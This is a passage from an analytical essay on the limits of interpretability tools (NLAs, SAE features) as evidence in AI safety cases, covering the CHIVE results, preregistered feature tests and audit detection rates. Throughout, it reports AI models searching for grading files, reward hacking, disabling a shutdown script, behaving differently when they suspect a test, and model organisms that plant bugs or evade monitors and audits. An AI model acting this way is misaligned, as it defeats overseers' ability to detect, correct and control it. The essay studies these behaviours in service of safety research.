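In one example where the NLA misled the predictor, a user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool, and stopped using it when the agent changed the setting. But the NLA's explanations at that name referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. With the transcript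 alone, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

The NLA also helped when Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The explanations showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. The predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change its answer.

These results are less surprising when compared with the auditing games. A planted flaw often shows up in a tool's output as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word or a mention of reward models, so an investigator can look for whatever is out of place. That doesn't work when a model misreads a function because of its parameter names, since the names are already in the prompt. The investigator needs to know whether they caused the misreading.

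### Could someone have guessed the same causes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. CHIVE mostly tests whether a tool helps someone judge an existing hypothesis, so an NLA could fail that test and still be good for generating hypotheses.

They support this use with several case studies, four of which Karvonen and colleagues later re-examined. The first two are the English prompt that received a Russian answer and the planned rhyme on "rabbit". In the third, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features pointed to the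 same conclusion. In the fourth, the model kept giving a wrong answer although its working reached the right one, apparently because it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA is especially useful because researchers don't have to ask it a question. In the Russian case, they find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. They add that if researchers asked an activation oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it might just guess yes.

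In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether thinking of these causes required an NLA. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had both finished training before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for their five best hypotheses. Each model made ten attempts, and a judge checked each attempt for the cause that the paper had reported.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
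|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning the rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The reported cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always find roughly the right explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder problem is working out which guess is correct, and the tools didn't help with that in CHIVE.

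The test somewhat favoured the guessers. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included clues. Other researchers had already published the rhyme result for an earlier Claude model, so the guessers may have known about it. A list of five guesses also doesn't show which one to investigate first, whereas the NLA's repeated references to Russian suggested one cause to investigate. Two of the four causes lay in the training data, which CHIVE's prompt edits cannot test. The NLA may therefore have saved the researchers time in those cases, but nobody measured this.

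Even so, the appendix seriously weakens these case studies as evidence that NLAs supply ideas people would otherwise miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they suspected a memorised answer in the fourth case before they used the NLA. The argument for NLAs as a source of hypotheses is stronger when there is no puzzling behaviour to describe. Karvonen and colleagues accept that an NLA could help to scan many transcripts for unusual output, or to find out what is wrong with a model organism.

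An NLA used for scanning still needs to produce leads worth following. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training doesn't reduce that rate. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments on the summaries used at the start of NLA training, which are Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. When the researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements, the resulting NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. NLAs were somewhat robust to milder changes. But the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true explanations, and the plausibility of an NLA's explanations may come largely from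 Claude's guesses.

### Where the tools might still help

Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor read-only access, because letting it edit the prompt or steer the model would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They note that CHIVE therefore provides no evidence against steering, and that it is unclear how well any predictor could do without running the experiment.

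The behaviours were mostly simple too, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. CHIVE is also a proxy, because in practice nobody needs a tool to predict what an edit does if they can run the model and find out. Developers use interpretability mainly for questions they can't check this way.

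In a comment on the online forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author discusses one such question, which is whether a model refrains from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Researchers could check this by making the test more realistic, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Another example is a model giving an answer that it knows is flawed, when the flaw is too subtle for people to notice. The co-author considers CHIVE a fair test and thinks less of the tools because of it, but never expected it to be where they would help most.

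There is some evidence that NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a transcript if any of the explanations indicated that the model thought it was in a test. In 10 of the evaluations, they counted more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. This supports using the NLA to compare evaluations. But the researchers don't claim that an NLA is the only way to detect such suspicion, and their measure doesn't establish whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

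In a summary of the CHIVE work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about what a model believed are often implicitly causal. For example, if a developer reports that a model thought its workaround for a permission check was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like theirs. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

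## What would turn a lead into a confirmed finding?

A developer can test the particular finding it wants to cite without waiting for interpretability tools to do better on general tests. One example is the "strategic manipulation" feature that was active while Claude Mythos Preview searched for grading criteria. In the monitoring pipeline, the feature only had to prompt someone to read the transcript. But suppose Anthropic wanted to claim that the feature shows when the model is manipulating its graders. Anthropic has not published the test described here, and the numbers in the example are illustrative.

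### Recording the search and stating the claim

The researchers start by recording how they found the feature. They might note that they read 12 transcripts, considered 40 features with suspicious labels, and dropped an earlier idea about a "secrecy" feature. Vaccaro's preregistration template calls for a similar history, including how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried and which models they used during development. Keeping this log during the search works best, because people forget ideas that went nowhere. The researchers will also need it when they repeat the search on a comparison system.

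Next they state the claim and its type. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to say whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. For this feature, the four might be:

| Type | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The feature was active in 5 of the 12 transcripts | A count |
| Predictive | In new transcripts, it will be active more often when the model manipulates a grader | New transcripts of both kinds |
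| Causal | Strengthening it makes the model search for grading files more often, and weakening it has the opposite effect | Steering |
| Mechanistic | The model represents a plan to manipulate its grader, and this leads it to search | Evidence about the steps in between |

Researchers can easily test one of these claims and report another. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, along with probes that detect it. That is a predictive claim. The title makes a stronger claim, that models know they are reward hacking, and a probe's success at detection can't establish that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering it, or represent the model's own judgement of it, and each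 of these claims needs a different test.

The Anthropic researchers in the example choose the predictive claim as their main claim and the causal claim as an additional one. They do not pursue the mechanistic claim.

### Freezing the feature and its label

In the plan, the researchers then fix everything they could otherwise adjust to get a better result. They specify the SAE, the layer and the feature's number, and define a transcript as positive if the feature's peak activation passes the monitoring pipeline's existing threshold.

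It also fixes the meaning of the label "strategic manipulation", which could otherwise cover almost anything a model does to get a good grade. The researchers define it as the model trying to influence its grade by a means its instructions forbid. An AI judge will sort the transcripts by this definition without seeing any activations. Under Vaccaro's template, which also covers AI judges, researchers commit to the judge's prompt and model version and state what they will do if it refuses to answer.

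Some researchers will find this too rigid for a young field. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have some sympathy with that view. They think it was good for interpretability to start without fixed standards, but that researchers now have enough experience to begin writing some. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

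A plan of this sort restricts only the test. Researchers can look at anything they like before and after it. If they find during the test that their definition was bad, they can write a better one and test that.

### Finding predictions that separate the explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that the feature responds to anything about grading, whether or not the model is manipulating anyone. More transcripts like the original would fit both explanations. The researchers therefore collect four kinds:

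- The model searches for grading files although its instructions forbid this.
- The model searches for grading files because the user has asked it to repair the grading script.
- The model misleads a simulated code reviewer, and no grading files are involved.
- The model searches for ordinary source files.

If the label is right, the feature should be active more often in forbidden searches than in permitted ones, and more often when the model misleads a reviewer than when it does ordinary work. If the feature responds to grading files, neither difference should appear.

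The permitted searches have to involve the same file names and commands as the forbidden ones. Otherwise, the feature could pass the test just by responding to the names and commands. The survey of SAEs describes testing labels on such "hard negatives", and adds that the right controls depend on the claim. For example, a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track that contrast when the words change, but this isn't required of a feature for a particular word.

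The plan must also say how many transcripts to collect. Suppose the researchers expect the feature to pass its threshold in 30 percent of forbidden searches and 10 percent of permitted ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent level, they need about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

transcripts in each group, where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.1 and p̄ is their average. This comes to 62.

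But the label has to pass two comparisons, and with an 80 percent chance of passing each, the chance of passing both is only about 64 percent. The researchers therefore choose 82 transcripts per group, or 328 in all, which gives each comparison 90 percent power and raises the chance of passing both to about 81 percent. They will first compare the two kinds of search for grading files, and make the second comparison only if the first succeeds. Because the order is fixed, they can use the 5 percent level for both without raising the overall chance of a false success.

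Confirming a lead takes time, which a developer about to release a model may not have. Generating the transcripts is fairly quick unless the behaviour is rare. If the model makes a forbidden search in 1 of every 50 runs, researchers need about 4,100 runs to collect 82 examples. Writing good scenarios and checking the judge's decisions will probably take longer, but researchers can do much of this before the model is ready and reuse it for later models. They also don't need to test every lead, and the developer can still publish an untested finding as a lead.

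### New transcripts, from the right model

The researchers must run the test on transcripts they have not seen. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, registered a plan before most of its analyses, but its code had already been developed using the full collection of papers. The study acknowledges that the plan "cannot convert a shared data partition into a held-out one", and treats a later year's papers as the clean replication.

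Researchers can also make it harder to look at test data too early. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which examines what neural networks learn about fluids, the software opened the test set only for the final evaluation script, and only if the registered plan was unmodified. The researchers had also recorded a hash of every network they were going to score. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

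The transcripts should come from the version of the model that people will use. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how badly an SAE can transfer between versions. It measures how much of the variation in a small language model's activations an SAE could account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score was 0.91 on the version used to train the SAE, but fell to −0.86 when the SAE was transferred between an early snapshot and the final model. Rotating the activations to line up the two versions raised it to 0.73.

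These snapshots were far apart, at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of training. In an even smaller model, an SAE still scored 0.90 to 0.95 between two later snapshots. A developer whose model changes every week may be able to keep the same SAE for a while, but it has to check that the SAE still works. It can do this by repeating the test on new transcripts from each version that matters, with the same scenarios, definition and pass marks. The plan should specify in advance how to realign the SAE if it stops working, for example by fitting a rotation on unrelated text. If the researchers instead look for another feature that seems to mean "strategic manipulation", their work is exploratory again.

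The version that matters may differ from the one released to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If the safety claim covers internal use, the researchers should test the version the company uses internally.

### What the feature has to beat

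Even if the feature separates the two kinds of search for grading files, other directions in the model's activations might separate them equally well. Korznikov and colleagues found that even SAEs with some parts frozen near random values produce interpretable features, so a sensible label is only weak evidence against this.

To check, the researchers rotate the activations at random, run the SAE on them, reset the thresholds, choose whichever of the 40 candidate features looks best on the original 12 transcripts, and test it on the new ones. They can repeat the search this way only because they logged it. If 2 of 99 rotations separate the groups as well as the real feature does, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. The check takes little compute, since the researchers can reuse stored activations and don't have to retrain the model.

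The researchers also have to compare the feature with what someone can learn from the text alone. They give the same transcripts to an AI reader that sees no activations. In this example the reader will probably do very well, because the transcript contains the instruction that forbids the search, so the feature could pass its test and still add nothing. To find out whether the feature helps, the researchers would need transcripts that leave the model's aim unclear, and would compare the reader's accuracy with and without the feature. None of the three tools tested in CHIVE passed this kind of comparison.

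### Three possible results

The table shows how many of the 82 transcripts in each group pass the threshold under three imagined outcomes.

| Kind of transcript | The label passes | The label fails | A weaker claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden search for grading files | 27 (33%) | 25 (30%) | 26 (32%) |
| Permitted search for grading files | 7 (9%) | 22 (27%) | 8 (10%) |
| Misleading a reviewer | 24 (29%) | 7 (9%) | 9 (11%) |
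| Ordinary file search | 6 (7%) | 6 (7%) | 7 (9%) |

When the label passes, both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The researchers have then confirmed that the feature predicts forbidden attempts to influence a grade, at least in these two forms. It is still not a good detector, because it misses two thirds of the forbidden searches. If 1 in 50 searches for grading files were forbidden, only about 7 percent of the searches it flagged would be forbidden.

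When the label fails, the feature is active almost equally often in forbidden and permitted searches. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −10 to 17 percentage points, which excludes the predicted 20. The results suggest that the feature responds to grading files, but this is a new lead, because the plan set no pass mark for it. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent upcoming choices, handles such a result well. It froze its thresholds, ran the test once on 293 pairs of cases and reported that the hypothesis had not met its criteria. Later exploration suggested a more precise hypothesis, which the paper says would need a fresh test.

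In the last column, the feature distinguishes forbidden from permitted searches, but is hardly more active when the model misleads a reviewer than when it does ordinary work. The researchers can report that the feature predicts forbidden searches for grading files in coding tasks, but they can't call it a feature for strategic manipulation. This weaker result counts as confirmed because they listed it in their plan as a possible outcome and put its test first. If they had thought of it only after the broader claim failed, they would have needed new data to confirm it.

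### Steering in both directions

To test the causal claim, the researchers must intervene on the feature. They give the model tasks in which it makes a forbidden search 20 percent of the time. They add the feature's direction at a strength fixed in advance, expecting the rate to rise to 30 percent, and subtract it, expecting the rate to fall to 10 percent. Steering might reduce searches only by making the model worse at everything, so they also add irrelevant directions at the same strength and check that the model can still write working code.

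Comparing the two steered conditions with each other takes 62 runs of each. The researchers also need to compare each with the unsteered model, because both amplifying and subtracting Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search for credentials. Smaller differences require many more runs. Telling 10 percent from 20 takes about 200 runs per condition, and telling 20 percent from 30 takes about 290.

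Even if both effects appear, the causal interpretation depends on assumptions. Steering might, for instance, activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu propose that anyone making a causal claim should:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
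- name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They object that researchers often report a good score, such as a large effect from steering, as if it also showed why the effect occurred. They audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them partly. Five treated a score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

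Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but this means very little because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract could hardly contain one. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions.

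The proposal is still sensible, since the need to state assumptions doesn't depend on how many people fail to do so. Lin and Liu answer the objection that it is premature by saying they don't require any particular theory of causation. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could prove false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes broader demands. It asks researchers to define the behaviour they want to explain and the kinds of explanation they will allow, and to report the uncertainty and how much even the best explanation gets wrong. It also asks them to compare the result with computational nulls and list the explanations they could not rule out. In the example, this last requirement would stop the researchers from writing "strategic manipulation" if "breaking a rule" fitted all four groups equally well. It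 seems to, since the forbidden search and misleading a reviewer both break rules. The researchers would have to report both readings or add a fifth group, in which the model breaks a rule that has nothing to do with its grade.

Lan and colleagues focus mainly on what happens to a paper's findings after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third study found that both were partly right. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticisms at any time, and a system for tracking which claims depend on which experiments. The tracking system would be particularly useful for safety arguments, because if someone later showed that the feature responds to rule-breaking in general, a developer could find every argument that had relied on the old label.

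### Pass marks and departures from the plan

Numerical thresholds can catch an explanation that falls slightly short, as McCann's work shows. McCann tried to completely explain a tiny network that tracks brackets, and set four thresholds before the analysis. One required the average difference between the explanation's outputs and the network's, on a standard measure, to stay below 0.0001. The result was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of loosening the threshold.

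Another threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing parts of the network. The planned prediction method produced correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five trained copies of the network, and three were negative. Without the threshold, someone might have reported only the best copy's result and called the method promising.

McCann then switched to another method that gave correlations above 0.999. But apart from small numerical errors, this method has to match the measured effect mathematically, so it could not fail. McCann acknowledges this and calls three of the four tests on the main network trivial for similar reasons. When McCann used one copy to predict effects in the others, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. That failure led to the discovery that separately trained networks can hold similar features in rotated positions.

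McCann's account of departures from the plan is less satisfactory. It describes a change to the training method as the only departure. But McCann had also planned to use the prediction method that failed, and to compare the network with a separately compiled program instead of an annotated copy of itself. The paper openly describes both changes but doesn't count them as departures, even though they made some of the tests trivial. A report should therefore state whether each departure made the test easier to pass.

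In the example, suppose the search tool crashed in 6 of the 328 runs. The researchers replace those runs before looking at any activations, report the change, and give the result with and without the replacements. If they noticed afterwards that the feature's average activation worked better than its peak, they could report that, but not as a confirmed finding. *Readable Is Not Steerable* marks each result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, a practice that lets researchers depart from a plan without hiding it. An interpretation chosen after seeing the results counts as post hoc even if it uses data from the confirmatory test.

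### Validating a finding on a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends a different norm. It encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time and then look for a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that indicates progress towards a more important goal. The team aims to explore for only two weeks, but says the ideal time will vary. Researchers may choose the proxy task after they have their insight. If they can't find a proxy task, they should usually move on.

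The task should not depend on interpretability concepts. The team would be less impressed by a feature whose top examples suggest test awareness than by a steering vector that makes a model blackmail people more often. The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied once they told it in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, so they didn't need to look at its internals.

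For the "strategic manipulation" feature, a proxy task might be to stop the model from opening grading files while preserving the quality of its code. If subtracting the feature did this better than adding a line to the prompt, the finding would be useful even if the feature's label were wrong. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that an insight should be both true and useful. A preregistered test checks only whether it is true, so researchers could easily spend a month confirming something nobody needs to know.

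But if researchers choose the task after the insight, they can try ten tasks and report only the one that worked, which is a weak test. Success also doesn't show that the label is right, because subtracting the feature might stop the searches by making the model more timid. The norm is meant for research teams deciding what to work on, and these problems matter less to them than to outsiders judging a safety argument. Researchers can easily combine the two approaches by choosing the task freely, then fixing the pass mark and the comparison methods before they run it on new data.

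The team gives an example from Anthropic of why it is important not to optimise for the final result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. After researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers could legitimately adjust this steering until it suppressed test awareness, but if they had adjusted it until the model misbehaved, the 8 percent figure would have been uninformative.

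Any measure loses value when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The earlier confirmation would also no longer apply if Anthropic trained a model until the "strategic manipulation" feature stopped firing. A developer that tries several training recipes and keeps the model with the cleanest result can cause the same problem without using the feature as a training signal, because it is selecting for models that pass. To limit the damage, the developer could withhold some test scenarios from the people who train the model, and replace those scenarios after a few uses.

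### Who should hold the plan?

Outsiders can't rely on a plan unless they know when the researchers wrote it. For one of the studies in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers recorded the plan's hash and the exact second they froze it. But the record is in their own private repository, and they acknowledge that nobody independent has confirmed the time. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) explains that a hash can show that a published file matches the one the researchers used, but not that the file existed before the data. Its researchers therefore call the study exploratory, although they had written a detailed plan.

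A developer could solve this by sending the hash to someone outside the company before running the test. The outsider would learn nothing about the plan from the hash, but would record when it arrived and later check the published plan against it. They would also need to publish how many hashes they had received, so that the developer could not reveal only the successful plans. With more access, the outsider could also keep the test scenarios and confirm which version of the model the developer tested.

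Evaluators who already work inside AI companies would be well placed to hold plans for interpretability tests and check them against the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The tasks it describes don't include holding plans for interpretability tests, but checking a plan against its results would fit naturally into such work.

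The terms of the pilot would allow some of this but not all. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but the public might never learn that a test on an internal model had failed. An agreement to hold plans should at least let the assessor publish the number of plans, their dates, and how many of the tests the developer has reported.

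Six weeks is also short compared with the life of a model. A plan filed in January may be for a test that the developer runs in April, after the assessors have left. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its own alignment or controls. Apollo Research may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

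Critics doubt that these arrangements are independent enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Outside evaluators have worked under tighter restrictions before. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

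Holding a plan requires much less access than judging a model's alignment, so even a restricted assessor could do it. An independent archive could also keep the hashes, and would outlast a pilot. But it could only confirm the plan's date, so someone inside the company would still have to check that the researchers had tested the right model, had not already seen the transcripts, and had reported every test they ran.

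## What weight should a safety case give to an alarm, an explanation and a clean search?

A developer deciding whether to release a model will probably have confirmed only a few of its findings about the model's internals, but it must still decide how much weight to give the rest. Using one rule for all of them would be a mistake, because a false alarm, a wrong explanation and a search that missed something do different kinds of damage.

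### What an alarm and a clean search do to the odds

Suppose 5 percent of models of some kind have a serious hidden flaw. Researchers search each model's internals with a method that raises an alarm for 60 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones. If there is no alarm, the search is clean. With these illustrative numbers, 1,000 models would give:

| | Alarm | Clean search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
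| Flawed models | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Share that are flawed | 24% | 2.3% | 5% |

An alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 5 to 24 percent, so the model is still probably sound. A clean search lowers the probability from 5 to 2.3 percent, a reduction of only about half, because 20 of the 50 flawed models pass.

The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10 percent and varies the detection rate.

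| Flawed models detected | Probability of a flaw after an alarm | Probability of a flaw after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 37% | 16% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the method flags flawed and sound models equally often, so a clean search is no evidence about whether the model is flawed, even if fifty researchers spent a month on it.

Raising the detection rate from 37 to 90 percent doubles the probability of a flaw after an alarm, but divides it by six after a clean search. Anyone who relies on a clean search therefore needs a good estimate of the detection rate. For an alarm, the false-alarm rate usually matters more. If a search is so broad that it flags 40 percent of sound models, an alarm raises the probability of a flaw to only about 7 percent.

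### When a doubtful alarm justifies a delay

A 24 percent chance of a flaw can be a good reason to postpone a release, even though it wouldn't support a claim that the model is flawed. Suppose an undetected flaw would do $500 million of damage, and a two-week delay would cost $50 million and give researchers time to find any flaw. At 24 percent, the expected damage is $120 million, so the delay is worth its cost. It wouldn't be at 5 percent, because the expected damage would be only $25 million. US health officials reasoned similarly when they recommended suspending the rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports.

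A developer that delayed after every alarm would hold back about three sound models for each flawed one. The policy would still save money in this example, because the 125 delays across the 1,000 models would cost $6.25 billion and prevent $15 billion of damage. It might not if the flaws did less damage or the delays were longer.

False alarms also use up reviewers' attention. Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describes AI monitors that read the text of employees' sessions with the model. One monitor flags about 1 percent of the traffic it covers. A second stage discards 95 percent of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher.

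The second stage can also discard real problems. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four.

It therefore makes sense to match the response to how much work it takes to check the alarm. If an alarm points to a particular transcript, someone can read that transcript within minutes. Delaying a release is reasonable when the possible flaw is serious and researchers have a way to investigate it. Without a way to investigate, they would learn nothing from the delay.

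### How often would the search have found a flaw?

Developers can't measure a detection rate directly on hidden flaws, because they don't know which models have them. They can measure it on model organisms. Anthropic describes five exercises in which it or its researchers tested methods from its alignment audits this way:

- Human investigators found the problem in a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned and had worked hard to make difficult to catch.
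- An automated audit found 7 of 10 odd behaviours in Claude Sonnet 3.5 models. These models had instructions to behave oddly, not special training.
- The automated audit rated four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their comparison models. A brief human review found serious deception in all four, but it also found milder problems in all four comparison models, because of how researchers had trained them.
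- A person working with an auditing agent identified all three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, and did not flag two benign models. The researchers had not trained the three variants to hide their behaviour.
- In the most recent exercise, a model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed it.

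In February 2026, before it reported the miss, Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that its methods "catch at least the large majority" of the behaviours studied, at least in weaker models. This was a fair summary of the results, but there were too few results to establish a high detection rate. If a search finds all n of n planted flaws, the 95 percent lower bound on its detection rate is the p for which pⁿ = 0.05. Finding 3 out of 3 gives a bound of about 37 percent. It would take 6 out of 6 to raise the bound above 60 percent, and 29 out of 29 to raise it above 90 percent.

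The false-alarm rate is even less certain. Flagging neither of two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent.

The exercises had 15 successes out of 19 in total, but they used different methods on very different flaws, so there is no single detection rate for that total to estimate. Researchers also chose the flaws, so they weren't a random sample of those that might arise in training, and real flaws could be easier or harder to find. Anthropic picked the behaviour in the latest exercise because auditing would struggle to detect it, so that miss does not show that audits overlook most real flaws. Szablewski and colleagues also found that detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant a flaw.

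The audits also relied heavily on simulated conversations and on people reading transcripts, not just on white-box tools. So even a precise detection rate for a whole audit would not show how often researchers would find a flaw from SAE features or NLA explanations alone. In AuditBench, such tools were no help on the targets trained most strongly against confessing.

Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that an audit may not detect behaviour that rarely or never occurs in tests and internal use. It says the model organism would do no harm in its current internal use, because nothing there triggers the behaviour. A new tool could change that. Anthropic's monitoring does detect the behaviour when it occurs, which is a good reason to have safeguards that don't depend on the audit. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Claude Mythos*. He thinks the exercise confirms that a misaligned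 model would pass all the evaluations by using fairly simple strategies, if training produced those strategies without anyone noticing.

A safety case can allow for this by stating which flaws a search could have found. Anthropic did so in the February report, after interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought the researchers would probably have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts, but probably not misalignment confined to contexts they hadn't studied.

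This distinction changes the numbers considerably. Suppose the 5 percent combines a 1 percent chance of a pervasive flaw, which the search detects 80 percent of the time, and a 4 percent chance of a flaw confined to rare contexts, which it detects 10 percent of the time. With the same 10 percent false-alarm rate, a clean search lowers the first probability to 0.2 percent and leaves the second at 4 percent. That is good evidence against a pervasive flaw, but the total risk falls only from 5 to 4.3 percent. Anthropic gives no measured rate for the interpretability work on its own.

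METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats "we found nothing" and "we would have found it" as separate claims. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, partly because the model could probably recognise the artificial scenarios and partly because METR knew of misbehaviour that made it suspect the assessment had missed other things. METR also noted that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour would count against its conclusion.

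METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It recommended that Anthropic never use certain assessment techniques while improving a model, so that those techniques would give a fairer picture of the model's general alignment.

A detection rate can also depend on how hard someone is trying to avoid detection. One of Anthropic's text monitors caught every transcript in an artificial set in which a model behaved dangerously, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a METR staff member. Averaging the two rates would be misleading. If a safety case has to rule out a model that hides its aims, researchers need to measure detection on models that do so.

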